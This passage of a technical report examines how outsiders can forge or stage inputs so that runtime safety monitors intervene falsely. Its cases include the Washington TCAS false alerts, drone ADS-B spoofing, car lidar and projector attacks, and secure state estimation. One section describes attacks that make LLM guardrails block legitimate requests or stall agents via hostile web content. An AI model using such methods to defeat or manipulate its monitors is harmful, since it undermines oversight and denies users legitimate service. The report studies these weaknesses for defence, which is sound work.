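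According to their letter, the FAA had approved the equipment for a particular frequency range, with filters to keep its signals out of neighbouring bands. The FAA determined that the Secret Service had operated the equipment outside those limits. The FAA had also received no notice of the activation, although the agreed procedures required it.

The letter is a second-hand account of an analysis that the FAA does not appear to have published. But the FAA's acting administrator, Chris Rocheleau, had already confirmed the main point at a public Senate hearing. According to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns*, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone technology, and that the Navy had used the same band as TCAS despite an FAA warning about interference.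 Rocheleau said this was correct when Cruz asked him. Cruz described the effect on the flights as inadvertent.

A Secret Service spokesperson said the agency "did not conduct any drone system testing" in the capital region that day (AirlineGeeks, *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*). The Navy did not respond to a request for comment.

The denial covers only testing. In their letter, Larsen and Thompson referred to an "activation" and asked whether it had been a test or a response to a possible drone. If the Secret Service had switched the equipment on to deal with a suspected drone, its statement and the FAA's analysis could both be true. Larsen and Thompson also asked which system was involved and whether the Secret Service had agreed to the FAA's conditions.

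Interference alone does not explain the steady altitude. Stray signals in the TCAS band could easily drown out or corrupt genuine replies, but it is harder to see how they would make an aircraft appear at 2,300 feet more than a hundred times. A device that transmitted well-formed replies could do that. Longo and colleagues suggest that a counter-drone system might in principle create false traffic deliberately to keep aircraft out of a protected zone. Neither Cruz nor the House letter describes the equipment as working that way.

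### Estimating where the signals came from

Longo and colleagues also tried to locate the transmitter, using only the affected aircraft's positions and RA messages. For the type of intruder that appeared at Washington, those messages include the intruder's distance and its direction relative to the airliner's heading.

The direction is the more useful of the two because a forger on the ground cannot easily falsify it. But it is imprecise, and about a third of the directions reported at Washington were outliers, so the method first discards those that disagree with most of the others.

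It then scatters many candidate positions across the map and tests each one against every remaining report. A candidate keeps its full weight if it lies within 6 degrees of the reported direction. Its weight falls as the error grows towards 27 degrees, the largest that the TCAS II specification allows, and is almost zero beyond that. The distance test is looser and accepts any candidate whose distance is between the reported distance and that distance plus the most that a forger could have taken off it. As the reports accumulate, the candidates that fit them best form a cluster.

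At Washington, the centre of the cluster was about 890 metres from the centre of P-56B, an area of restricted airspace near the approach. This broadly agrees with the FAA's finding of a source at a government site nearby. Longo and colleagues knew of that finding but did not use it in their calculation.

Two of their figures are easy to misread. They give P-56B a likelihood of 94.1 per cent, but this is relative to the most likely location on the map, not the probability that the transmitter was inside P-56B. They also report that messages from the first two aircraft narrowed the source to 4.3 square kilometres, but that area is a 33 per cent confidence region, so according to their method the source was about twice as likely to be outside it as inside.

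In simulations of the kind of attack they consider most plausible, the median error was 855 metres, so the distance to the centre of P-56B is about the same as a typical error. The real error may have been larger, because the simulations gave a random direction to only one report in ten.

The method assumes a single stationary transmitter. When Longo and colleagues simulated moving sources to test this assumption, the median confidence region grew from about 5 square kilometres to 155. The small region at Washington is therefore some evidence that the source was stationary.

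### Accident or attack

Longo and colleagues found that a transmitter on the ground probably produced the false aircraft, and they showed in a shielded enclosure that equipment could generate suitable replies. They call their analysis compelling evidence suggesting that an attack on TCAS in flight has already occurred, but it establishes less than that because neither finding identifies the operator or the purpose.

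They acknowledge this, writing that "detection alone does not constitute attribution". They point out that a foreign state might place a transmitter near restricted airspace to cast suspicion on the US government. Government equipment in the same place would have produced the same map, so the location is not enough to tell the two apart.

The FAA's analysis is stronger evidence about the source because it identified particular equipment, and the head of the agency publicly confirmed the cause. From what is known, the more likely explanation is that a government system affected airliners by mistake. The operator's intent is still partly unclear, since they could have deliberately created a false aircraft as a barrier to drones without intending any airliner to react to it.

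Whichever account is right, external radio signals made collision avoidance systems on several airliners order descents when there was no threat. The alerts occurred among ordinary traffic at a busy airport, which shows that false aircraft can cause RAs outside a laboratory, where the 2024 test took place. If the alerts were accidental, they are consistent with CISA's view that attackers are unlikely to exploit the flaw. Longo and colleagues briefed CISA before publication and say that it is updating its advisory.

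The people involved could do little to stop the alerts. Controllers saw no matching aircraft on radar, but they could not cancel an RA and had no quick way to tell a malfunction from outside interference. Four weeks later, a Delta crew leaving the same airport received an RA caused by real aircraft, which were Air Force jets. AirlineGeeks reports that the crew responded to it and then asked the controller whether there had been "an actual aircraft" below them.

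The case is a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed. The counts omit flights that made the same approach without an alert. A government installation may also have had more power or a better site than an outsider could obtain.

### Official findings since then

The House letter mentions an internal investigation by the Department of Homeland Security and asks for answers by 21 April 2025. No official technical account of the alerts appears to have become public since. Neither the FAA nor the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, had released an explanation when Longo and colleagues wrote their paper.

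In February 2026, Shepardson still attributed the alerts to the Secret Service and the Navy in *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025*, citing the FAA and Cruz. A brief closure of El Paso airport over the testing of a counter-drone laser at a nearby Army base had prompted the article. After officials briefed senators on later counter-drone incidents in March, Cruz said the senators had urged the Pentagon, the border agency and the FAA to coordinate much better, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

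The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its July 2026 report, *Aviation Cybersecurity*, states that there have been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, the electronic systems used to operate an aircraft. Longo and colleagues had published their claim of an attack five months earlier. GAO's statement is weak evidence against their claim because it was made in passing, in a report on how two agencies divide and carry out their cybersecurity work. It is consistent with the FAA's explanation, under which there was no attack.

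By November, GAO was giving a different account. Its *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* refers to several cyberattacks over the years, including spoofing and jamming, that delayed flights and put safety at risk. The two statements can be reconciled because the later one concerns communications, both in flight and on the ground. A forged reply to TCAS falls between an attack on communications and an attack on avionics, because the attacker falsifies a radio message without breaking into the avionics, and the avionics then act on it.

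The November article accompanied a September report on threats to aircraft communications, also titled *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026). GAO found that the FAA had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had not finished assessing the risks or the possible remedies. The FAA also had no defined way to detect all such threats in real time. Such detection might have revealed the source of the Washington alerts while they were still occurring.

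WMAL's *FAA Faces Electromagnetic Spectrum Security Gaps* (2026) reports that the FAA had no separate risk assessment for seven of the eight radio-dependent systems GAO examined. For those seven, the FAA relied on a general assessment that does not cover how a particular threat would affect a particular system. The Department of Transportation responded that the FAA was strengthening its risk assessments and would try to improve its outreach to the rest of the industry.

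## Which inputs of a runtime monitor an outsider can influence

The false aircraft at Washington reached the airliners over an open radio channel. Runtime monitors on learned controllers read many other inputs, such as laser scans, camera images, motor currents and text. An outsider with cheap equipment can influence some of these from kilometres away, but cannot change others without touching the machine.

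### Forged readings and staged scenes

An outsider can forge a reading, making a sensor report something that is not there, like the aircraft at Washington. An outsider can also stage a scene by changing what is in front of the sensor, which then reports it accurately. For example, if someone stands a cardboard figure in the road, a car's camera and laser scanner will both correctly report an object there.

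An override based on a forged reading is a false intervention. In a staged scene, by contrast, the monitor applies its rules to accurate data. If the staged object is harmless, the override is closer to a deliberately provoked nuisance alarm. If a person steps in front of a moving car to make it brake, the danger is real and braking is correct, whatever the person's motive.

Forging sensor data usually takes equipment suited to the particular sensor, which the manufacturer can redesign to make forgery harder. Staging a scene may take only a prop, and cryptography cannot prevent it because the data is not falsified. But the person staging it normally has to be there, in view of cameras and bystanders, and stops one machine at a time, whereas a single radio transmitter can affect every aircraft in range.

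In aviation, staging is hard because an attacker would have to fly a real aircraft with a working transponder towards an airliner, in airspace that controllers watch on radar. This is one reason research on collision avoidance has concentrated on forgery. On the ground, staging is often easier than forgery.

### Drones that listen for other aircraft

A drone flying beyond its operator's sight needs a way to detect other aircraft. *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Riedel, 2025) distinguishes cooperative sensors, which depend on signals that other aircraft transmit, from non-cooperative ones, such as radar and cameras. ADS-B receivers are cooperative. They work over long distances and can receive more than an aircraft's position, but they depend on whoever is transmitting to be honest.

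American drone operators rely heavily on ADS-B In to detect other aircraft. To fly a small drone out of sight, an operator currently needs an FAA waiver and has to explain how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. According to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), the FAA had approved more than 1,000 of these waivers by December 2025, most of them for drones that use ADS-B In.

Some drone operators rely on staff to avoid other aircraft. At one operator GAO met, staff watch nearby aircraft from an operations centre and direct the drones away from them. Other drones carry software that manoeuvres automatically. A forged broadcast can mislead both, because it gives the staff and the software the same false aircraft to avoid.

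The aviation problem therefore applies directly to these drones, and forgery is easier against them than against an airliner. To fool an airliner's collision avoidance system, a forger must also send well-timed replies to its interrogations, because the system uses their timing to measure distance. A drone that only listens to broadcasts doesn't measure distance, so the forger can claim whatever position suits the attack.

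Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the radios needed to forge ADS-B messages as inexpensive but give no price. They should cost less than the roughly $10,000 assumed for the 2024 attack on TCAS II, which was harder. The transmitter has to be within radio range of the drone, but that range can be long. One company told GAO that its drones detect aircraft a few miles away.

Riedel explains that standards for drones include a "remain well clear" function as well as last-moment collision avoidance, because a drone has no pilot on board to keep a sensible distance from other traffic. This function acts before a collision is imminent, so a false aircraft that only appears to pass nearby could be enough to divert a drone.

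*UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of communication security for drones, describes the same weakness. An attacker can create a fake object at a critical position, and false information about surrounding conditions can force drones to change course and make their missions less likely to succeed. The survey adds that authenticated messages would shut out an outsider if the other drones are trustworthy. A hijacked drone could still send false positions with valid credentials.

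The case rests mainly on how these systems work. Ghazanfari and colleagues note that few public, vendor-neutral trials have measured how well ADS-B withstands attack at the traffic densities expected over cities. No figure comparable to the 44 per cent that Smith and colleagues found for ACAS X is available for commercial drones.

An outsider can also influence the drone's estimate of its own position. The drone compares this estimate, which usually comes from satellite navigation, with the coordinates that other aircraft broadcast over ADS-B. Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics*, describe how forged satellite signals can give a drone a false location, in some cases allowing an attacker to divert and steal it. Even if ADS-B broadcasts were authenticated, a false location could make a distant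 aircraft seem close or trip a geofence, a monitor that keeps a drone inside a permitted area.

### What a second sensor adds

Many people in aviation want drones to carry ADS-B and another way to detect aircraft, such as a camera, a microphone array or a link to a radar on the ground. Pilots' groups call this "ADS-B Plus". Their main reason is that some aircraft do not broadcast. Gliders and balloons may have no electrical system to power the equipment, and the FAA can let military and police aircraft fly with it switched off.

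As a second reason, FAA officials told GAO that the other sensor can still detect aircraft if someone jams or spoofs GPS over a wide area. This protects the drone from missing a real aircraft. Whether it also stops the drone from maneuvering to avoid a false one depends on how the software combines data from the two sensors.

One company's drones have FAA approval to use ADS-B together with acoustic sensors, and they avoid an aircraft automatically once either sensor detects it. This rule is sensible for catching real traffic, because one sensor can detect an aircraft that the other misses. But a forged ADS-B broadcast is enough to trigger an avoidance maneuver, even if the microphones detect nothing. The acoustic sensors also give an outsider a second input to influence, for example by playing the sound of an engine.

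If the drone instead waited for both sensors to agree, a false broadcast would have no effect, but the drone could miss real aircraft. Acoustic sensors pick up wind and road traffic, and cameras have trouble distinguishing aircraft from birds. Extra equipment also makes the drone heavier and so more dangerous if it hits something.

Two sensors that look independent may also share data. Sagetech Avionics' *Hybrid Onboard and Ground-Based Sensor Integration of ACAS Xr DAA* describes FAA-funded flight tests in North Dakota between April and July 2025. ACAS Xr is the ACAS X variant for helicopters and similar aircraft, and its version for uncrewed aircraft must receive data from at least one non-cooperative source. Sagetech installed a prototype on two drones and on a Cessna that stood in for a third, and flew 270 encounters with real light aircraft.

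One of the two ground radars supplied no altitude data, so the engineers matched its tracks to ADS-B reports where they could and took the altitude from those reports. The other radar network forwarded ADS-B data instead of its own whenever ADS-B data was available. In both cases, some or all of the data in the radar channel came from the aircraft's own broadcast, so a monitor that used it to confirm the broadcast would be checking the broadcast against itself.

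These arrangements were reasonable for a test of whether the equipment could work together, and a finished product might differ. But they show that someone assessing a monitor has to trace each number back to the measurement it came from, not just count the sensors.

The tests also show why designers favour ADS-B. The prototype tracked the other aircraft essentially all the time when ADS-B and transponder replies were available. The first ground radar tracked it about 75 per cent of the time on average, below the required 95 per cent, and in one example its track lagged by about three seconds. In the example that Sagetech Avionics plotted, the prototype selected ADS-B when both sources were available. At times it displayed a single aircraft as two, one from each source. A system that has to tolerate such disagreements in normal operation cannot treat every mismatch as a sign of forgery.

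The problem extends to air taxis, the electric passenger aircraft that several companies plan to fly over cities. Ghazanfari and colleagues expect ACAS Xr and ACAS Xu (the version for larger drones) to be relevant to these aircraft. In dense, low-level traffic, false tracks could trigger needless advisories or hide real conflicts among clutter.

### The US rules in December 2026

The FAA approves flights beyond visual line of sight case by case, through waivers and exemptions, and will continue to do so until a final general rule takes effect. It proposed that rule, Part 108, in August 2025. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July. The statutory deadline is 7 December.

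The proposal would make right of way depend partly on broadcasts, according to FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened part of the proposal for comment. A drone would normally have priority over a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position, but would have to yield to one that does. It would also have to yield to all crewed aircraft in the controlled airspace around busier airports, over the most densely populated areas, and wherever an aircraft was taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.

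Under this scheme, anyone who can forge a broadcast can make a nonexistent aircraft appear real. The drone would have to yield to it, just as a pilot must follow a resolution advisory (RA) triggered by a false aircraft.

The proposal limits the requirement to detect non-broadcasting aircraft to controlled airspace around busier airports and to flights over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a drone could comply using broadcasts alone. Some commenters objected that the extra detection equipment would be too expensive and that its safety benefit was unproven. Others wanted the FAA to make every crewed aircraft at low altitude broadcast its position. Drones would then miss fewer aircraft, but they would also depend more on broadcasts that anyone can imitate.

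More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the original proposal were about right of way. In January 2026 the FAA asked seven further questions, mostly about cheap portable devices that could broadcast an aircraft's position. It asked whether such a device could warn its user of a malfunction and whether it could protect the user's anonymity. It did not ask how a drone could tell that a broadcast was genuine.

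Elsewhere, the proposal would impose cybersecurity duties on commercial operators, manufacturers and companies that supply automated data services to drones, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone*. Better protected company networks would make it harder to take over a drone, but a person can transmit a false position by radio without entering those networks.

The United States generally bars drones from transmitting ADS-B, because large numbers of them could saturate the frequency. Yu and colleagues report that European regulators share this concern and that researchers are looking for alternatives. A new system for drones to announce themselves to each other could include authentication from the start, without having to work with equipment already installed in airliners.

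### False obstacles for cars

Self-driving cars detect obstacles mainly with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues studied whether forged laser returns could make driving software detect a nonexistent obstacle close in front of the car. The machine-learning software that identifies objects in lidar scans did not recognise the false points as an obstacle until the researchers optimised their pattern. About 75 per cent of attempts then succeeded against Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu.

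They then simulated the consequences. In one scenario, the software braked from 43 kilometres an hour to a standstill within a second, and in another, the false obstacle kept the car waiting at a traffic light. They did not attack a moving car. Apollo's ordinary perception and planning software processed the false obstacle, and the braking command came from the main controller, not from a safety monitor overriding it. A monitor that used the same list of objects would have received the same false obstacle, but a monitor with its own sensors might not have.

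In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected the image of a pedestrian onto the road, and a Tesla Model X driving on Autopilot braked. A road sign shown briefly on a digital billboard made the car stop in the middle of the road. Such projectors cost a few hundred dollars, and a billboard can affect passing cars without anyone standing beside the road.

The projected pedestrian is close to the border between forging and staging, but it is best treated as a staged scene. Nobody was on the road, yet the camera correctly recorded light that was really there, and the software then misclassified a flat picture as a person. Authenticating the camera's images would not have prevented the error, because the camera would have sent the same picture.

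In the Tesla tests, the car's main driving software reacted. The researchers also tested the Mobileye 630, an add-on device that monitors the road and warns a human driver. The device is a safety monitor separate from the controller, which in this case is the driver. It gave false notifications about projected road signs. Because it cannot apply the brakes, these notifications are closer to a false traffic advisory (TA) in an aircraft than to an RA.

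Most early spoofing experiments used a single older lidar model, so Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024) tested nine models in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, which helps them pick out their own reflections. These features made it much harder for an attacker to insert a fake object of a chosen shape, but an attacker could still make real objects disappear from the readings of some newer models.

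In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested this second kind of attack outside the laboratory. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance* reports attacks on a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour and from as far away as 110 metres. Its main result concerns hiding objects, which causes a car to miss real dangers. The most realistic recent evidence on lidar is therefore about attacks that prevent necessary braking, and it gives less support to the idea that an attacker could force a modern car to stop for nothing.

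*MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that could add, remove or move objects in the output of an automotive radar without knowing the radar's settings beforehand. Many cars use radar for automatic emergency braking, a safety system that overrides the human driver. The researchers measured the radar's output but did not show that a production car would brake in response, which would also depend on the car's camera and on how its software weights the data from each.

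None of these experiments made a separate monitor override a learned controller. They show that outsiders can influence the sensors such a monitor might use from the roadside, in some cases at modest cost. How much this matters for a particular car depends on whether its monitor shares those sensors with the main software, and manufacturers publish little about that. Sudden braking is a separate concern because a car that stops for a false obstacle may have traffic behind it.

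### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco began stopping driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The group, Safe Street Rebel, opposed plans by the operators Cruise and Waymo to expand their services. Kerr described the protests for NPR in *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars* (2023). A car with a cone on it stayed where it was until somebody removed the cone. Waymo called the practice vandalism.

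This took no electronics and no knowledge of the software. A cone costs a few dollars, and the activists could reuse it. But somebody had to walk up to each car in public, in front of its cameras.

The sensors correctly detected an object on the bonnet, but it is less clear whether the object was dangerous. A human driver would have got out and removed the cone, but a driverless car cannot do that, and it may have no reliable way to tell whether the object is blocking a sensor or about to fall into the road. Stopping was a defensible response to an unusual situation, but it left a working car stranded, so it counts as a provoked nuisance alarm.

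The weakness is also hard to remove without creating a worse one. A car that ignored objects on or just above its bonnet might also ignore a person leaning over it. Engineers could teach the software to recognise traffic cones, but the activists could then use another object.

Public accounts of the protests do not identify which part of the software kept the cars still. It may have been a fixed rule, the main driving program, or a separate monitor such as a shield or a Simplex decision module. Whichever part was responsible, the protests show that outsiders could easily and repeatedly make a machine fall back to a stop.

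### Monitors that read only the machine itself

Some monitors need no information about the outside world. They may limit a motor's current, a battery's temperature, the speed of a robot's joints or a drone's bank angle. These readings are close to a trusted channel because they come from inside the machine, so a remote outsider has no signal to imitate.

A wired connection does not by itself make a channel trustworthy, because where a measurement originates matters more than how it travels the final distance. In the tests by Sagetech Avionics, the prototype on one drone received its position over a private cable from a small GPS receiver, but the receiver still took its signals from the open air.

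An outsider can influence even a measurement made entirely inside the machine. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, Son, Shin and colleagues (2015) tested whether sound could disturb the tiny gyroscopes that measure a drone's rotation. Seven of the 15 gyroscope models they tested were susceptible. Of two drones with susceptible gyroscopes, one lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. The sound came from very close by. It disrupted the main flight controller, and no monitor was involved, but a monitor reading the same gyroscope would have received the same bad data.

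An outsider could also break into the machine's computers. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the mobile phone network and interfered with its transmission and brakes. An intruder with that much access could feed a monitor false internal readings, but would have little need to, because someone who can already command the brakes does not have to trick a safety system into applying them.

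People nearby can still create the conditions that trigger a monitor. Many robots designed to work beside people stop when an arm meets unexpected resistance, and anyone can trigger this by pushing the arm. The force is real and the sensor measures it correctly. Few outsiders could get near enough to try this in a locked factory, but a delivery robot on a pavement meets strangers all day.

A monitor that relies only on internal readings protects against fewer hazards. A limit on a drone's bank angle can prevent a loss of control, but it cannot prevent a collision with a helicopter, because the drone's internal readings don't include the helicopter's position. A monitor that has to prevent collisions needs an external source of information, though designers can choose which one to trust.

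### Guardrails that read other people's text

Language models also have runtime monitors, usually called guardrails. A guardrail is a program, often a second language model, that reads requests, answers or proposed actions and blocks any it classifies as unsafe. All of its input is text or arrives in a similar form.

In a simple conversation, most of that text comes from the user. Users who provoke a refusal harm only themselves, so the first condition hardly applies until the software adds text from elsewhere. A company's application may wrap every request in a stored template. An agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) may read web pages, documents and messages written by strangers. The outsider does not have to be nearby or own a transmitter.

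*LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) measured whether an attacker could make safeguards reject legitimate requests. Most earlier security research had looked at harmful requests that get through. The study tested several versions of Llama Guard, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, and chatbots with their own safety training. The legitimate requests came from existing collections and included general questions, programming tasks, mathematics and reading comprehension. In the most favourable setting for the attacker, Llama Guard 3 blocked more than 97 per cent of the legitimate requests.

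The first of the attacker's two advantages in that setting was the ability to add text to the victim's requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could gain this ability through a flaw in the victim's software or by persuading the victim to adopt a malicious template. This is more access than a stranger normally has, and the 97 per cent figure does not account for the difficulty of getting it. Someone who could already alter files on the victim's computer could do harm more directly, though the harm would be easier to notice.

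The attackers' second advantage was a full copy of the safeguard to practise on. This is realistic for Llama Guard, because anyone can download it, as researchers did with the ACAS X code. The study also considered attackers who could only send queries and see the answers, which is more usual for attacks on a commercial service.

Other tests assumed that the attacker could tamper with the model's training. In one of them, a ChatGPT model then refused 78 per cent of users' requests. This threat comes from insiders and suppliers. It resembles altering the cost tables of ACAS X before installation and has little to do with false readings.

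Outsiders can influence a monitor more easily when the agent it checks reads outside material, because they need only publish text where the agent will find it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that hostile content in such material can greatly slow the guardrails that check an agent's actions. The agent cannot proceed until the guardrail has finished, so a delayed verdict stops the work just as a false one does.

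The distinction between forging and staging is less sharp for text. When a guardrail wrongly blocks a request because of words on a web page, the words are really there, as the cone was really on the bonnet. The only error is the judgement that they make the request dangerous. A digital signature could prove who published the page and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the publisher meant well. An agent that read only pages from trusted publishers would be of little use for searching the web.

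## Whether a monitor can tell a forged danger from a real one

Suppose a car has three sensors that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the true distance is 40 metres. An attacker makes one of them read 12. If the monitor uses the middle of the three readings, it still gets 40, and it would for any number the attacker chose.

If the road is clear but the attacker makes two of the three sensors read 12 metres while the third reads 40, the middle value is 12 and the car brakes unnecessarily. The monitor would receive the same readings if an obstacle stood 12 metres ahead and the attacker had forged only the third sensor to hide it, so any rule that brakes for the real obstacle also brakes for the forged one.

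With two sensors, a monitor can detect a single forgery because the readings disagree, but it can't determine which reading is wrong. Correcting for the forgery requires a third sensor.

### How many honest sensors it takes

Real machines rarely carry three identical sensors. A drone might measure its position by satellite and its speed with another sensor, then combine the readings with a model of how it moves. A machine's state is the set of numbers that fully describes it at a given moment. Secure state estimation means working out that state when an attacker may have forged some of the readings.

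*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) solved the problem for linear systems, in which the readings and the next state are weighted sums of the numbers in the current state. The attacker controls up to q sensors and can make them report anything. The monitor can always recover the true state if and only if, after any 2q sensors are removed, the rest would still determine it. Later papers call this property 2q-sparse observability. In the car, any one sensor determines the distance, so three sensors tolerate one forgery and five tolerate two.

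The number is 2q rather than q because a forger can exploit honest readings too. Suppose only 2q sensors would read differently in state A than in state B. If A is true, the attacker can forge q of those sensors to read as they would under B, and if B is true, the attacker can forge the other q to read as they would under A. The monitor receives the same data in both cases, so it can distinguish every pair of states only if each pair differs on more than 2q sensors.

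In symbols, the state follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) and the readings are y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t), where e(t) is zero for every sensor that the attacker does not control. For every difference z between two different states, more than 2q sensors must each have a nonzero entry at least once in the sequence Cz, CAz, CA²z and so on. The matrix A matters because a difference that no sensor shows at first may appear in the readings once the machine has moved.

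*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) compares the problem to error-correcting codes, which can repair a garbled message only if valid messages differ enough from one another. In its example, an attacker can corrupt two of five sensors. The readings fit one state if sensors 4 and 5 are corrupted, and another if sensors 2 and 3 are. Each state matches three of the five sensors, so a majority vote cannot decide between them.

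### When an attacker chooses the errors

Designers usually describe a monitor's reliability by how often it goes wrong in normal use. Suppose each of the car's three sensors is badly wrong once in a thousand readings, independently of the others. Two will then be wrong together about three times in a million. That is a fair estimate for faults, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who controls two sensors and can make both wrong at once, by the same amount, whenever they choose.

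Fawzi and colleagues point out that the standard ways of handling error do not apply to forged data. Some control methods assume that disturbances stay within a known limit, and others assume that they follow a known probability distribution, but forged data need not satisfy either assumption.

An anomaly detector limits what an attacker can do without being noticed. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026) calculated this limit in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*. Their detector raises an alarm when the sensor readings differ from the predicted ones by more than a threshold. The attacker controls every sensor but keeps the difference below the threshold. In their worked example, with the threshold set just high enough to rule out false alarms, the bound on the error in the estimated state was 1.22 in normal use and 19.37 under attack, about 16 times as large.

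They also simulated a safety filter, a monitor that changes the controller's commands as little as safety allows. When the filter allowed for an error of 1.22, the attacker steered the system into the unsafe region. When it allowed for 19.37, the system stayed safe, but the filter had to keep it much farther from the boundary, even when nobody was attacking.

A lower threshold leaves an attacker less room to forge data undetected, but it also raises more false alarms from ordinary noise. Stafström and colleagues prove that if the threshold rules out false alarms, the calculated error bound under attack is at least as large as the bound for normal use, and rarely equal to it. A robust monitor must therefore generally allow some false alarms, and even allowing them may not make it robust. In the researchers' worked example, no threshold met the condition they had derived for robustness. On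 1,000 randomly generated systems, however, they could often lower the threshold by a quarter without many more false alarms.

The simulated attack hid a real danger. But the error bound limits the size of an error, not its direction, so an attacker could use the same margin to make a safe system appear close to the boundary.

Most guarantees for runtime monitors do not cover forged sensor data, because they assume the system's true state is known. In *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint*, Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues (2022) analysed at least ten architectures, including Simplex, against an intruder who takes over the controller's software. They explicitly assume that nobody can spoof or jam the sensors from outside. A system that meets their definition of resilience to cyberattack can therefore still brake for a forged obstacle.

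### A monitor for a mobile phone network

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) combines secure state estimation with runtime monitoring in a mobile phone network. A learned controller balances the load between cells, the areas that the network's antennas serve. A Simplex monitor switches control to a verified fallback when the network approaches overload. Much of the monitor's data comes from phones, and an attacker can own some of them.

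The design uses three regions, each inside the one before. In the safe set, no cell is overloaded. In the recoverable set, the fallback can still bring the network back to normal without an overload on the way. In the trigger set, the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge. Hobbs and colleagues' "constraint set" corresponds to Al-Eryani's safe set, and their "safe set" is closer to the recoverable set.

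Al-Eryani considers a monitor that intervenes only after the network has left the trigger set. Without measurement noise or reaction delay, this monitor keeps the network safe against an attacker who forges up to q channels (individual measurements) if and only if the network is 2q-sparse observable. The guarantee holds whatever the learned controller does.

One half of the proof shows that if the condition holds, the monitor can work out the true state despite the forgery, so the usual Simplex guarantee applies.

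If the condition fails, some pattern of load is visible on at most 2q channels. The attacker, who in this model can also influence the learned controller, can use that pattern to push the network towards overload and forge half of the affected channels to hide it. The other half still give abnormal readings, but the monitor would receive the same data from a normally loaded network where those channels were the forged ones. Because the monitor must not interrupt the normal network, it cannot interrupt the overloaded one either.

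The main simulation has six cells in a ring and eight channels, six derived from phones and two from counters inside base stations. It tolerates one forged channel.

However, a monitor does not always need the full state, only enough information to determine whether the network is safe. Failing to distinguish two states does no harm if both are safe or both are unsafe. Al-Eryani uses this to prove a weaker condition, which requires that any difference still hidden after 2q channels are removed be irrelevant to safety. How much this helps depends on what the operator counts as unsafe.

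| What the safety condition covers | Forged channels tolerated |
|---|---|
| Load in all six cells | 1 |
| Load in one cell | 2 |
| Load in two cells on opposite sides of the ring | 2 |
| Load in three adjacent cells | 1 |
| Load in three alternating cells | 1 |
| Total load on the network | 3 |

The narrower conditions also protect less. A monitor that checks only the total load can miss an overloaded cell if its neighbours are quiet.

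### Interrupting a safe system or missing an unsafe one

When a safe state and an unsafe one produce the same readings, a monitor has to treat them alike. If it intervenes, it will sometimes interrupt a safe system, and if it does not, it will sometimes miss an unsafe one. Less noise, more computing power or a better detection algorithm would not help, because the readings are the same in both cases. A monitor that decided at random would sometimes make each mistake.

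Designers can still choose which mistake to risk. Al-Eryani ran five monitors against the same attack, without noise. The learned controller really was driving the network towards overload, which begins at a deviation of 1 from the target load.

| Monitor's rule | Fallback took over | Largest deviation | Overload? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe one plausible state, which the attacker selects | Never | 52.9 | Yes, at step 16 |
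| Fit all the readings as closely as possible (least squares) | Step 14 | 0.770 | No |
| Intervene when the plausible states disagree (fail-closed) | Step 5 | 0.228 | No |
| Intervene when any plausible state is outside the trigger set | Step 13 | 0.580 | No |
| The same, but using out-of-date estimates | Step 18 | 18.5 | Yes, at step 16 |

None of these takeovers was a false intervention, because the danger was real. The least-squares monitor underestimated the load but still reacted in time. Al-Eryani advises against it for other reasons.

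Al-Eryani's preferred monitor intervenes when any plausible state is outside the trigger set. It cannot miss a danger as long as the true state is among the plausible ones, which is always the case without noise. It also let the learned controller run eight steps longer than the fail-closed monitor did. However, the decoder estimates the state as it was several steps earlier, so the monitor has to carry that estimate forward to the current step. The monitor in the last row failed because it did not do this.

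The preferred monitor offers less protection against false interventions. When the network is safe, an attacker can forge the readings so that an overload becomes one of the plausible states, and the monitor will hand over control. A theorem in Al-Eryani's paper shows that, below the required level of observability, forged readings alone can make the plausible states spread without limit, and "the architecture sits in fallback permanently". This conflicts with an earlier statement in the paper that the monitor gives up availability, meaning the continued use of the learned controller, only when the attacker drives the network near the boundary.

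A designer who wants a monitor to catch every danger must accept that an attacker who controls enough sensor channels can trigger the fallback at will. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the fallback does. It may be worthwhile if the fallback balances phone traffic only slightly less efficiently.

### What trusted channels change

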